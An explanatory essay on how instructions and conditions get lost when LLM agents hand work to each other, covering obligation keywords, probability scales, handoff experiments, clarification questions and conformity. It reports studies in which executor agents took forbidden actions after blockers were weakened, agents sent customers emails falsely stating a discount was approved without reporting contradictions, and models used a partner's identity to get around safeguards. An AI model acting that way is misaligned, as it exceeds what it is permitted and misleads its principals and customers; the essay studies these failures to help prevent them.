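Engineers have long had conventions for words that express obligation or permission. RFC 2119, a 1997 document on writing internet standards, reserves MUST and SHALL for absolute requirements, SHOULD for recommendations that allow exceptions for a good reason, and MAY for options. *ReqSeek* (2026) describes a similar convention in ISO 29148, an international standard for writing requirements, where "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "will" only a fact or an intention. An agent that followed this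 convention strictly wouldn't treat "the worker will keep the 300 records" as an order.

*One Step at a Time* (2026) tested the RFC words on an agent. The researchers used them to rewrite companies' written procedures, and the share of tasks that the model DeepSeek V3.2 completed rose from 61% to 83% across 12 areas of work. Little of this gain came from the keywords, since inserting them alone had made a negligible difference in early experiments. The successful version also named the exact tool and parameters for each step, gave thresholds for decisions and spelled out the exceptions. "You MUST" makes a step mandatory, which helps only if the agent knows what the step involves.

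### Fixed scales for probability

Kent tried to fix the meaning of "probable", as RFC 2119 later did for "must". He and a colleague first matched eleven expressions to eleven probabilities, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions, and settled on five bands. His opponents, whom he called "poets", thought the numbers gave language a false precision. He also had trouble getting people to keep to the list, since nobody could tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written in was not on it. A later CIA introduction to his essay says his effort "did not prevail".

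Others have since adopted the idea. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets a scale for US intelligence analysts, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses one in its reports.

| Expression | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 87–99% (as "highly likely") | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
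| Even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Possible | No number, by rule | Not on the scale | Not on the scale |

Standard scales for probability terms define the same words differently, so an instruction to "use standard probability terms" doesn't specify which definitions apply. A 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but not under the IPCC's scale. A model's training text probably included both scales, along with millions of ordinary uses of the word. If agents are to share a scale, both the sender and the receiver need the table itself in their instructions.

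None of the scales gives a number for "possible". Kent reserved it for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose chances nobody can estimate, and he wanted writers to stop adding adjectives to it. For agents, this rule is probably more useful than any of the numerical ranges. The planner can write "possible, and I have no basis for a number", so the worker knows to find out rather than guess.

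A table in the instructions takes only a few dozen tokens, and agents don't object to its style, so Kent's practical obstacles mostly don't apply. It is unclear whether models would follow the table, but experiments by Tang and colleagues give a partial answer. They gave GPT-4 a list of past measurements, such as heights, and asked it to choose from a short list of expressions the one that described the chance of the next value falling in some range. GPT-4 did better than chance on all their measures. But it scored high on one of them by choosing the same expression even as the next value became more certain to fall in the range, and its score fell steeply on a stricter version that didn't accept this. GPT-4 is an older model, and the expressions it chose from had no numbers beside them.

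Even when both agents follow the same scale, some uncertainty remains. Under ICD 203, "likely" covers 55% to 80%, so a worker with a threshold of 70% can't tell from the word whether the planner's estimate is above or below it.

Agents can avoid this by sending plain numbers. If the planner has a figure of 37%, converting it to a word and back can only lose information, and even GPT-5.5 loses 4.5 points on average. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people tend to prefer words when they speak and numbers when they listen, but an agent can suit the listener and send the number.

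Numbers can also mislead. People treat round figures such as 50% or 65% as approximate, but may assume that 52% is more precise than it is. The estimate itself may also be inaccurate. Ulmer and colleagues found that the stated confidence of five commercial models differed from their actual accuracy by up to 44%. Writing "37%" instead of "possible" gives the receiver the sender's estimate but doesn't make that estimate more accurate. Saying where the figure comes from helps the receiver tell a count from a guess.

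A probability is also ambiguous unless the agent states which event it refers to. "37% legal hold" could mean a 37% chance that at least one of the 40,000 records is on hold, or that 37% of the records are. The planner's email listed 300 records on hold, so the correct figure would be 100% under the first reading and less than 1% under the second.

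## What is lost when agents summarise and pass on each other's work?

Numbers and dates make a message harder to misread, but they help only the agents that receive them. Suppose the retailer's planner tells the worker that 300 of the 40,000 customer records are under legal hold. The worker then writes a plan for a third agent, which runs database jobs at night: "Move inactive customers to cheaper storage. Check with legal if needed." The night agent sees neither the lawyers' email nor the planner's message, so it doesn't know that any records are on hold.

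Like the planner's original one-line message, this handoff is underspecified because it lacks a fact that the receiver needs. Summaries easily have this problem because their writers have to guess what the reader will need. The night agent can't spot the gap, because a plan with a missing exception reads as smoothly as a complete one. The same kind of gap appeared in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs when agents delegated across principals.

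### How small losses add up

A hop is one step of relaying a message from an agent to the next. Suppose that each hop keeps a given condition with probability 0.9, and that what happens at one hop has no effect on the others. After *n* hops, the condition survives with probability

0.9ⁿ

which is 0.81 after two hops, 0.59 after five and 0.48 after seven. If a job has three such conditions, all of them survive five hops only 21% of the time.

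Real hops aren't independent. Some conditions are easier to keep than others, so more survive a long chain than the formula predicts. If half of all conditions always survive and the other half survive each hop with probability 0.8, on average 90% still survive the first hop, but 66% survive five hops instead of 59%. Weakened wording has the opposite effect. If an agent turns "must" into "should", the condition survives that hop, but the next agent has less reason to pass it on. A lost condition can also return if a later agent reads the original or hears the fact from someone else.

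### From a test report to an advertisement

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how much factual accuracy was lost along a chain of three agents. An engineer agent read a technical report on a product and wrote an interpretation of it. An advertising designer agent drafted copy from the interpretation alone, and a product manager agent polished the draft without seeing either earlier document. GPT-5 then compared the advertisement with the report and scored the drift from 1 (complete factual agreement) to 10 (invented claims).

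The average scores for five products, with three runs each, ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score of 4 to 6 means that the advertisement left out important limits, for example by calling a product "beach-ready" when it was waterproof only in pools. A score of 7 or 8 means a severe inaccuracy. Huang and colleagues also counted 61 separate errors. The agents mostly removed limits (32 omissions) or strengthened claims (24 exaggerations), with only three misrepresentations and two fabrications.

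The experiment doesn't separate the effect of passing information between agents from the effect of the copywriting task. Copywriters are supposed to make a product sound good, and the experiment didn't test whether a single agent writing an advertisement straight from the report might have exaggerated almost as much.

### The four fields of a blocker

An omission does more harm when the missing item is a condition on what an agent may do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied such conditions, which they call blockers. A blocker rules out certain actions until somebody resolves a problem. The table shows a blocker's four fields for the legal hold.

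| Field | Complete handoff | Weakened handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not move or delete these 300 records | Some records may need extra care |
| Unresolved prerequisite | The lawyers have not released the records | Legal raised a point about old accounts |
| Responsible authority | Only the company's lawyers can release them | Someone should check |
| Permitted fallback | Move the other 39,700 and report the 300 | Not mentioned |

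A reader of the right-hand column would still learn that there is a legal question. Sun and colleagues distinguish between information that is still available and information that still guides what the next agent does. In their own example, an agent has to send a vendor a redacted summary before a deadline, and a reviewer finds that the required security approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing, then asks to send the summary anyway.

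The experiments used invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data, changing audit logs or sharing restricted documents. For each task, the researchers fixed in advance what the blocker was, who could lift it, which actions it ruled out and what the agent could do instead. A reviewer agent with the full record identified the blocker, another model call wrote the handoff, and an executor agent chose an action from a list. The executor saw the handoff and the goal but not the full policy. It was told to stop if the handoff stated an explicit blocker, but not if it gave only a caveat.

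The main experiment had 1,296 runs on six model configurations, including versions of Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every run, so any later loss came from the handoff. Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff no longer made the action depend on resolving it, because a field was missing or the wording had turned the requirement into a caveat. They separately counted how often the executor chose an action the task forbade.

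| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it over directly | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral: left the approval for someone later to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression: summarised it over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Convergence: repeated that the matter was low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: made it one adjustment to a plan already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
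| Precedent substitution: pointed to an earlier, similar approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compression that kept the fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Milder versions of some of these rewritings, such as a deadline placed ahead of the blocker, weakened about a third of the blockers.

Ownership deferral led to the most forbidden actions, although repeated compression weakened more blockers. A summary that loses the blocker may also lose some of the push to act, whereas a note that someone will deal with the approval later gives the executor a reason to go ahead. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment didn't vary the blocker's strength and the push to act separately.

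These percentages measure how much damage each type of rewriting does, not how often agents rewrite blockers that way, because Sun and colleagues set up each type deliberately. They also told the executor that caveats don't block, so some of the forbidden actions follow directly from its instructions. The "several hops" were also simulated, because one model wrote every stage in a single response. In a small check with real sequences of agents, built with the AutoGen and LangGraph frameworks, repeated compression weakened the blocker in all 16 runs.

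The share of weakened blockers varied widely by model. Across all conditions, including the undamaged ones, it ranged from 16.2% with the largest Qwen model to 70.4% with DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% but never took a forbidden action. In a smaller set of runs, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened only 2.9%.

To check the scoring, Sun and colleagues had five other models judge 240 handoffs without telling them which condition each came from. The majority judgment matched the original scoring 93% of the time on whether the handoff still enforced the blocker, but only 65% of the time on whether it named the responsible authority, so the figures for that field are less reliable.

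### A safe action after a damaged handoff

A test that checked only the final action would have missed much of the damage. In a separate test of compression, with 48 runs for each version, a light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers but led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff over two simulated hops weakened all of them, and 54.2% of the runs ended in a forbidden action. Although no more blockers could be weakened after that, the share of runs ending in a forbidden action rose to 83.3% with three hops and 79.2% with four, where the wording also stressed delivery.

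Sun and colleagues next gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, to two executors, for 128 runs. They then repeated these runs after changing either the handoff or the executor's instructions.

| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Executor checks for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
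| All restored except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All restored except one of the other fields | 90.6–92.2% | 0% |

An instruction to check for authorisation nearly ended the forbidden actions, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. The damage matters when somebody uses the handoff again. If the retailer's night agent is cautious enough to ask the lawyers, the 300 records are safe for now. But the plan in the file still has the line "check with legal if needed", and next month's agent may not be as cautious. An auditor who later reads the plan won't learn from it that the records were on hold.

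The stop status had the largest effect on behaviour. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%, because telling an executor that an approval is missing does not tell it to wait. Adding only the authority cut them to 21.9%, and adding only the fallback cut them to 10.9%. Someone still needs the prerequisite and the authority to resume the work after the agent stops.

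Restoration worked this well partly because Sun and colleagues already knew what was missing and could copy it from the original record. They also updated the handoff's status flags and, when they restored the fallback, made it the recommended action. The result is good evidence that executors follow a complete handoff, but a deployed system would have to detect the omission itself and would need access to the original record to restore what was lost.

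### The finance manager's hedge

Sun and colleagues deliberately rewrote one narrow kind of content, blockers. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) followed several kinds of content through a longer chain without telling any agent to distort them. EAIR, from Microsoft Research, LMU Munich and Notre Dame, is a set of simulated workplaces in which agents with different roles and permissions do office work.

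In the handoff scenario, a customer wants an 18% discount to renew a contract. At a meeting, one finance manager says they are personally inclined to support it, going by the numbers. The pricing committee, which has to approve such discounts, wasn't at the meeting and hasn't received a request. A deal agent, the only agent that sees the meeting transcript, writes a summary of it. Other agents then update the sales database, prepare a forecast and draft an email to the customer, and a sales agent decides whether to send the email.

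Ma and colleagues ran this 150 times, with ten models from several developers. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each document with the facts and had to support each verdict with an exact quotation. The table gives the share of documents that misstated each kind of content at three points in the chain.

| Content | First summary | Sales database | Email as sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's hedge | 93.8% | 54.9% | 36.0% |
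| Whether anyone had decided | 2.1% | 28.7% | 25.0% |
| Whether anyone had applied for approval | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.2% |
| Issues still open | 18.5% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| Scope | 0% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

The deal agents dropped the hedge in 137 of 146 first summaries, but the scope hardly changed anywhere in the chain. A single survival rate per hop would describe this badly. An average of, say, 90% could combine facts that almost always survive with qualifications that almost always disappear at once. Agents in this scenario kept what the discussion was about and lost how firmly anyone had committed to it. (The lower figures for the hedge in later documents don't show that agents recovered it, since the judge assessed different documents, which may have had less to say about the manager's view.)

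The hedge often disappeared before any agent made a false claim. The first summaries rarely stated that someone had approved the discount. That error most often appeared first in the sales database, in 41 runs. The database's status field accepts four values, none of which can show that one manager likes the idea but nobody has asked the committee. The notes field holds only 200 characters, so the agent has to leave things out. If the summary it reads has no hedge, it has little reason to be cautious about what it records.

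The database entry and the deal summary disagreed in 50 runs. In 41 of these, the agent that combined them chose the version that committed the company further. It never reported the contradiction. In one run, an agent recognised that the approval was missing but later sent the customer an email claiming that the company had approved the discount.

Errors about the decision or the application appeared somewhere in 96 runs. Later agents caught 60 of them, 35 when the sales agent decided whether to email the customer. In total, 100 runs ended with an email to the customer, and 38 of these emails misstated the status of the discount. The number of misstatements per model ranged from 1 in 15 runs for Grok 4.3 to 9 in 15 for DeepSeek V3.2, and GPT-5.6 Terra made the error twice.

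Ma and colleagues also varied the workflow, with 30 runs per version. The original version produced nine false emails. Telling agents to prefer the less committed version when documents disagreed reduced this to five, and the agents still sent as many emails as before. Removing the time pressure also reduced it to five, but largely because agents sent fewer emails. Adding four fields to the database raised it to 12, and agents consulted the approver least often in that version. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may have treated the filled-in fields as a substitute for checking. All these differences amount to a few runs, so they are tentative and would need more runs to confirm.

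The runs also all use much the same story, about one discount, and the database seems designed to cause trouble. The 94% figure therefore does not show how often agents drop hedges in general, though it comes from ten models rather than a single weak one.

Agents also lose facts about people in handoffs. In another of Ma and colleagues' scenarios, an agent summarises a contract review for an approver on a form that has no space for the reviewer's name. The reviewer's identity reached the approver in 9 of 240 runs. In 123 runs, the approver got a warning about a risk without learning who had raised it or how qualified they were. In a third scenario, an employee's assistant asks a specialist agent for help but doesn't tell it which information the employee is allowed to see. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. When Ma and colleagues attached the employee's identity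 and list of permitted fields to each request, this happened in none of 20 new runs.

The discount scenario was harder to repair. Three of 20 new runs still ended in a false email, while the other four scenarios had no such failures in 20 runs each after their repairs.

### Where several branches meet

The agent that had to reconcile the database with the summary was at a merge, a point where an agent receives several messages and writes one. In *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) measured how much information agents lose at merges, using 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems. A language model drafted most of the tasks, and humans checked all of them.

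One study measured information loss by placing a tracer, a unique string such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, in one agent's material and recording how far along the chain it appeared. A score of 100% means that the tracer reached the last layer of agents. Qwen-3.5-35B scored 94.0%, GPT-4.1 mini 80.3% and Llama 3.1 8B 62.6%. Only an exact copy is scored as preserved, so a correct paraphrase counts as a loss. This is reasonable for identifiers, which must be exact to be useful.

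The pattern of connections between agents mattered about as much as the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, tracers scored 96% to 100% when agents could write to each other directly, 78% when the work branched out like a tree, and 50% when separate branches converged on one agent. At each hop, agents in converging networks dropped the tracer 1.6 to 5.0 times as often as agents in a simple chain, depending on the model.

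Mazumder and colleagues attribute this to the merging agent's position. In their example, a configuration agent specifies a verified software image, and a security agent, working from other material, specifies a different one. The deployment agent receives both with no indication of which takes precedence, and it writes a complete, valid configuration that uses the wrong image. An agent in a chain does not have to choose between competing messages.

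Mazumder and colleagues tested each pattern on tasks that suited it, so converging networks and chains had different tasks. The effect held when they balanced the comparison by field and difficulty, but they didn't run identical tasks under every pattern. They also didn't test whether losing a tracer led to worse work. The four models were small or old by 2026 standards, and the strongest of them lost the least.

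The benchmark's measure of constraint decay tests whether an agent keeps following a rule in its own standing instructions when its colleagues' messages treat breaking the rule as normal. Llama 3.1 8B broke the rule in 10.1% of its turns and Qwen-3.5-35B in 0.9%. Because the rule stayed in the agents' instructions, a handoff couldn't have lost it. The rates aren't comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, whose tasks and models differed, but they suggest that an agent is more likely to follow a rule in its own instructions than one that reaches it through messages other agents have rewritten.

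### When splitting the work still pays

Every handoff costs tokens and may lose a condition, so the split has to bring a benefit that outweighs both. A rough model shows how the two sides compare. One agent completes the job with probability *s* at cost *c*. A team costs *k* times as much and would succeed with probability *t* if the conditions always arrived, but each of its *n* hops keeps them with probability *q*. If a completed job is worth *V*, and a lost condition ruins the job, then splitting pays when

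*V* × (*t* × *q*ⁿ − *s*) > (*k* − 1) × *c*

Suppose a completed job is worth $50 and a single agent does it for $1 with a 70% chance of success. The team costs four times as much, near the lower end of the range Anthropic reports, and would succeed 90% of the time if its handoffs lost nothing. These figures are invented, apart from Anthropic's range. The table shows the team's average gain or loss per job compared with the single agent.

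| Hops | Each hop keeps the conditions 90% of the time | Each hop keeps them 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$2.50 | +$6.10 |
| 2 | −$1.55 | +$5.22 |
| 3 | −$5.20 | +$4.35 |
| 5 | −$11.43 | +$2.68 |

With the weaker handoffs, using a team is worthwhile only if the work changes hands once, but with the better ones it is still worthwhile after five handoffs. Improving the handoffs can therefore help more than improving the workers. If the work changes hands twice and each handoff preserves 90% of the success rate, a team whose workers never fail would succeed only 81% of the time. If each handoff preserved 98%, a team whose workers succeed 90% of the time would reach 86%.

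The model treats a lost condition as only a failed job, but breaking a legal hold does more damage than that. If each lost condition also causes $1,000 of damage, and a single agent with the lawyers' email in its context never loses the condition, a team with one handoff is worth using only if it keeps the condition at least 99.3% of the time. Assuming that the single agent never loses the condition favours it, since it can also overlook an email or lose it when the software trims its context.

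Splitting work among agents makes most sense when a team does it much better than one agent, handoffs are rare, and few conditions have to be passed on with the work. Anthropic's web research fits this well. Software work divided by role is a poor fit because every role depends on conditions that only the planner learned.

A developer can also avoid relying on agents' messages to carry an important condition. The planner could save the 300 customer numbers in a file, so that the night agent reads the list itself instead of a repeatedly summarised description. But each agent still has to pass on the file's location, and Mazumder and colleagues found, using tracers, that identifiers get lost too. For a legal hold, it is safer to lock the 300 records in the database, so that no agent has to remember them.

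## Why do agents rarely notice a misunderstanding or ask about it?

A lock on the 300 records would stop the night agent with an error message, but misreading an instruction produces no error. A language model continues from whichever reading its context makes most likely, and the text that follows is just as fluent when that reading is wrong. If a detail is missing, the model can supply a plausible one. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019, and a question that doesn't say which year it means. A standard model combines the two figures into one wrong answer without indicating that there were two.

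Tool errors reveal only some misunderstandings. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds a component that questions the user after a tool call fails for lack of information. That helps when a required value is missing, but a command that deletes 40,000 records by mistake runs without an error. Agents may also hide a missing value by making one up. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites Noisy-ToolBench, a test with deliberately faulty requests, in which agents tended to do this rather than ask. An agent's stated confidence does not help much either, since Pitre and colleagues found that debating agents became more confident even when their answers were wrong.

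Researchers offer several explanations for why agents don't ask. Training may reward answers over questions, the prompt may not allow questions, the agents may track each other's knowledge poorly, or they may too readily accept what another agent tells them.

### Recognising an ambiguity without mentioning it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models classified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones correctly. When simply asked the questions, the models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of responses. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant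 Wikipedia passages made all the models answer more accurately and ask for clarification less often.

The gap between recognising an ambiguous question and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct labels may have come from over-labelling. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and caught only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions. People often pointed to an unclear scope ("Where did fighting happen in WWI?"), while models more often pointed to names that several people share. The retailer's "old customer records" is also unclear in scope. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had asked them to answer the questions, which gave them little reason to ask for clarification.

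Su and Cardie attribute the habit to training, in which human raters reward responses that look helpful, so models learn to answer without raising doubts. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* also treats the habit as hard to remove by prompting alone, and uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to ask and how to word the question. If such training works, it shows that rewards can change how often a model asks, but not that earlier rewards caused models to ask so rarely.

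### Agents without permission to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) shortened 500 bug reports, leaving out details that coding agents needed. The agents worked either from the short reports alone or with the option to question a second model that had the full reports. They asked questions only when the prompt explicitly told them they could.

Many worker agents aren't permitted to ask questions, and some have nobody to ask. A subagent in Anthropic's research system would have to end its run to ask its lead agent a question. If an annotator marks a run in such a system as a "failure to ask," the fault may be in the software.

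Prompts can clearly change what agents do when something is missing. Sun and colleagues' executors, for example, took almost no forbidden actions when instructed to check for visible authorisation. But that instruction specified what to look for, whereas an agent with only general permission to ask must notice for itself that it needs to.

People have a way round this. In a block-building game, *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared models with human builders who followed another player's instructions. Both asked sensible questions when the instructions left out something obvious, such as which way a row of blocks should face. Only the humans also asked "like that?" after a move, or interrupted to check a pattern they thought they had spotted. A builder can ask "like that?" without suspecting a mistake, and so can discover a misreading that felt certain. (A pilot's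 readback has the same advantage.)

### What the other agent knows

The planner should still mention the legal hold rather than rely on the worker to ask about it, because the planner has read the lawyers' email and should realise that the worker hasn't. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure "deficient theory of mind", and Cemri and colleagues think it explains much of the trouble between agents in their traces.

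ToMAS, the pilot benchmark by Ishfaq and Melo, is the most direct attempt to test this on real failures. Its questions come from the 39 Berkeley traces in which an agent had clearly misjudged a partner. The two researchers separately classified 18 sample traces and agreed on 17 (kappa = 0.92).

Of the 39 traces, 36 are from MetaGPT. In one trace, a coder writes a time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23, and a tester goes ahead without checking the format. The model being tested sees the conversation up to the mistake and has to say what the other agent knew or believed, what the acting agent should have done, or both.

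For a final test, the researchers built 28 more items from the traces of Magentic-One. The only model they tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is tiny by current standards and passed 2 of 28. Two trained versions, one taught on the ToMAS items and the other on items from an existing coordination test, passed the same two with identical answers. The researchers traced this to a training setting so low that the models' weights barely changed. The scoring was also weak, because an answer passed if it shared enough wording with the reference answer, and both passes came from similar phrasing. ToMAS therefore provides almost no evidence yet about how well current models keep track of a partner. Its main contribution is a way to turn recorded failures into test questions.

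Ishfaq and Melo cite stronger evidence of a weakness, from games and simulated households. Models scored above 80% on questions about a shared environment but below 40% on questions about what their partner knew. In another test, EnactToM, leading models could report a partner's beliefs correctly and still score 0% on the hardest tasks that required acting on them. If asked, a planner might likewise say that the worker hadn't read the email, yet leave the legal hold out of its handoff.

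### Recognising and adapting to another model

Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, tested the more basic question of whether a model can tell which model it is dealing with. They showed models from five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) a text by another model, from the same family or a different one, and asked which family had written it. The texts included mathematical solutions, code, summaries and answers to political questions.

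Models were best at recognising their own family, but this may be largely because they tend to name themselves. On the mathematics texts, GPT models recognised their own family with an F1 score of 0.37. (F1 combines how many of a family's texts a model finds with how often it is right when it names that family.) If the five families were equally common, a model that always named itself would score 0.33. Across families, accuracy was 33.8% for models that had probably appeared in the identifier's training data and 14.9% for newer ones, compared with 20% for random guessing. A model therefore can't rely on recognising a partner released after its own training.

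Telling a model who its partner is worked better. In another experiment, one model explained 100 mathematics problems to another, which then solved them. When the explaining model was told the solver's name, weaker solvers gained up to 10% in accuracy, partly because the explanations had more structure, such as bullet points. Strong solvers gained almost nothing. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that knowing the receiver hardly changed the best wording, but their messages were short factual questions, which leave less room for tailoring than explanations do.

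A developer can add the receiver's name to the sender's prompt using only a few tokens. From the name, the sender can infer what the receiver can generally do, but not what it has read recently. Choi and colleagues also found that models could use a partner's identity to please a judge or get around safeguards.

### Deferring to another agent

A receiver may also stay silent because it accepts what it is told. Reid and colleagues use the term "conformity bias" for agents reinforcing each other's errors instead of judging independently. In the debates of Pitre and colleagues, agents first saw each other's answers in the second round. In that round, reasoning errors became less common and errors of premature agreement became more common.

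Their counts of how majorities changed are more mixed. About a third of the debates that began with a wrong majority ended with the right answer, while 9% of those that began with a correct majority ended with a wrong answer. (Both figures are calculated from the published shares.) On the ethics questions, debate did more harm than good by this measure, correcting 11% of the wrong majorities and overturning 17% of the correct ones.

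A correct majority that switches away from its answer is better evidence of deference than a wrong majority that stays wrong, because each agent in the wrong majority may be keeping its own mistaken answer. Correct majorities abandoned their answers fairly rarely. Debaters also see rival answers, whereas a worker in a handoff has only the planner's message, which arrives as an instruction, so there is less to prompt doubt. Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents, which never returned to a source to check a peer's claim, are closer to the handoff case.

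The four explanations apply to different failures. Poor tracking of a partner's knowledge best explains why the planner omits the hold. Training and prompts better explain why a worker that could see two meanings of "archive" picks one without asking. The evidence is strongest for prompts, since researchers have changed them and seen the agents' behaviour change.

### What a question gains

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) isolated the benefit of asking first. One agent had an error code, and another had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no decisions, one per code. Messages could use only 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit, the team answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the other agent sent the code first, the team answered all 100 correctly. If both agents already knew the code, asking for it made no difference.

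The advantage of asking also vanished when the holder could compress the whole manual into one message. A compressed manual of 1,024 entries fit into 256 tokens, but the reader got 3 of 25 cases wrong until the researchers gave it more room to reason. A question let the holder pick out the one entry that mattered, so the reader had less to work through. But the question has to include the right information. A small Gemma model left the code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges, and its team got 35 correct with asking and 37 without.

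In this experiment the asker always knew what it was missing. The night agent doesn't, because nothing in its plan suggests that a legal hold exists. It could still ask a general question, such as whether any of the records are exempt.

*AgentAsk* uses a separate small model to read each message between agents, decide whether to query it, and choose whom to ask. The developers first trained this model to imitate a stronger one, then used reinforcement learning. Adding it to four existing multi-agent systems raised average scores on mathematics, general-knowledge and programming tests by 3.3 to 3.5 points. Using GPT-5 in its place raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points.

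The clarifier settled 82.5% of cases of missing content with a single question, but only 58.3% of unclear references. A case counted as settled if no further question was needed, which doesn't show that the answer was right. Since the study compared systems with and without the clarifier, some of the gain may come from having a second model review the work.

### The cost of asking too much

If agents ask by default, the questions soon become a burden. Suppose a planner with 100,000 tokens in its context has 20 workers, and each asks three questions. Answering the 60 questions separately means processing about 6 million tokens, before any savings from reusing earlier computation. Meanwhile the workers wait, and the questions take up space in the planner's context.

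*LHAW* (2026), a test on long tasks with details removed, defines over-asking as repeating a question, asking for something already in the task, or asking at least three questions that improve the result too little to justify asking them.

Asking too many questions can make agents less accurate as well as slower. On a programming test, removing *AgentAsk*'s penalty for repeated questions made it 15% slower and lowered its accuracy from 83.6% to 81.3%. The added cost also depends on which model asks. On a set of school mathematics problems, using GPT-5 to ask the questions added 34% to the cost, while using a small model added 4.9%, with nearly the same accuracy.

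*Ask on Demand* (2026) tested how to choose which questions to allow. Three agents worked separately on copies of the same task and could ask each other about their findings. Each request had to state what the agent needed, what it already knew, and which decision the answer would affect. A small model, called the gate, then approved or refused the request.

To train the gate, the researchers replayed recorded runs from the moment of a request, finishing the job several times with the request granted and several times with it refused. They labelled a request worth approving if granting it gave a better final result, or an equal result at lower cost.

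| Policy | AppWorld tasks completed | Tokens, compared with no communication |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 53.9% | 1.00 |
| Every request granted | 56.7% | 1.13 |
| Untrained gate | 57.5% | 1.11 |
| Trained gate | 62.8% | 1.09 |

The gain from unrestricted asking is within the noise, since the first figure varied by about 5 points between repeated runs. The trained gate's gain is more convincing, though it comes from 120 tasks and three runs. The ranking was the same on an online shopping test, with smaller gaps. These agents were exchanging discoveries rather than clarifying instructions, so the figures don't show how much a gate would help at a handoff.

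The gate approximates a simple rule, which is to ask only when the answer could change the action. With *p* the chance that the answer changes what the agent does, *L* the loss this would avoid, and *c* the cost of asking, a question is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Whether an agent should ask a question depends less on how unsure it is than on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a question costs the retailer $2. The worker doesn't know whether to name the files by date or by customer number, so it has an even chance of choosing wrongly, but renaming them costs only $1. The question is worth 50 cents, so the worker should just pick one. The worker may be 98% sure that no records are exempt, but moving a held record would cost $10,000, so that question is worth $200 and the worker should ask it.

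The agent has trouble estimating *p* because it is the one that misread the message. A worker that sees only one meaning of "archive" will put the chance of a surprise near zero and never ask. *AgentAbstain* tests whether agents know when to ask by pairing tasks in which an agent should ask with close variants in which it should go ahead. Until agents do well on such tests, a developer can require them to ask before certain types of action. If the retailer's worker always had to ask about exemptions before moving or deleting records in bulk, it would ask one extra question per job, even when it suspected no misunderstanding.

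## Does training on the same text give agents a shared language?

A rule that makes the retailer's worker ask about exemptions works even when the worker doesn't suspect a misunderstanding. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which computers use to exchange data over the internet, has a similar rule. The sender computes a checksum, a number derived from a packet's contents, and sends it with the packet. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the numbers differ, and the sender then transmits it again. Agents that write to each other in English learned the language from much the same text, but they have no equivalent of a checksum to reveal misunderstandings.

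### What a protocol has to provide

A protocol is an agreed set of rules for communication. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), it specifies what data the parties exchange, how they structure it, when they send or acknowledge it, and often how they handle errors. Agents that hand each other work need agreed meanings, so that the sender and receiver understand a message as the same task. Their developers need a test to check that a new agent uses terms the same way as the others. Someone also has to detect the errors that still occur.

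Training on similar text gives agents many shared word meanings. But developers can't test whether a model uses a word such as "archive" correctly, because English has no specification to check it against. Training also doesn't give agents a way to detect misunderstandings, because misreading a sentence doesn't trigger an error message.

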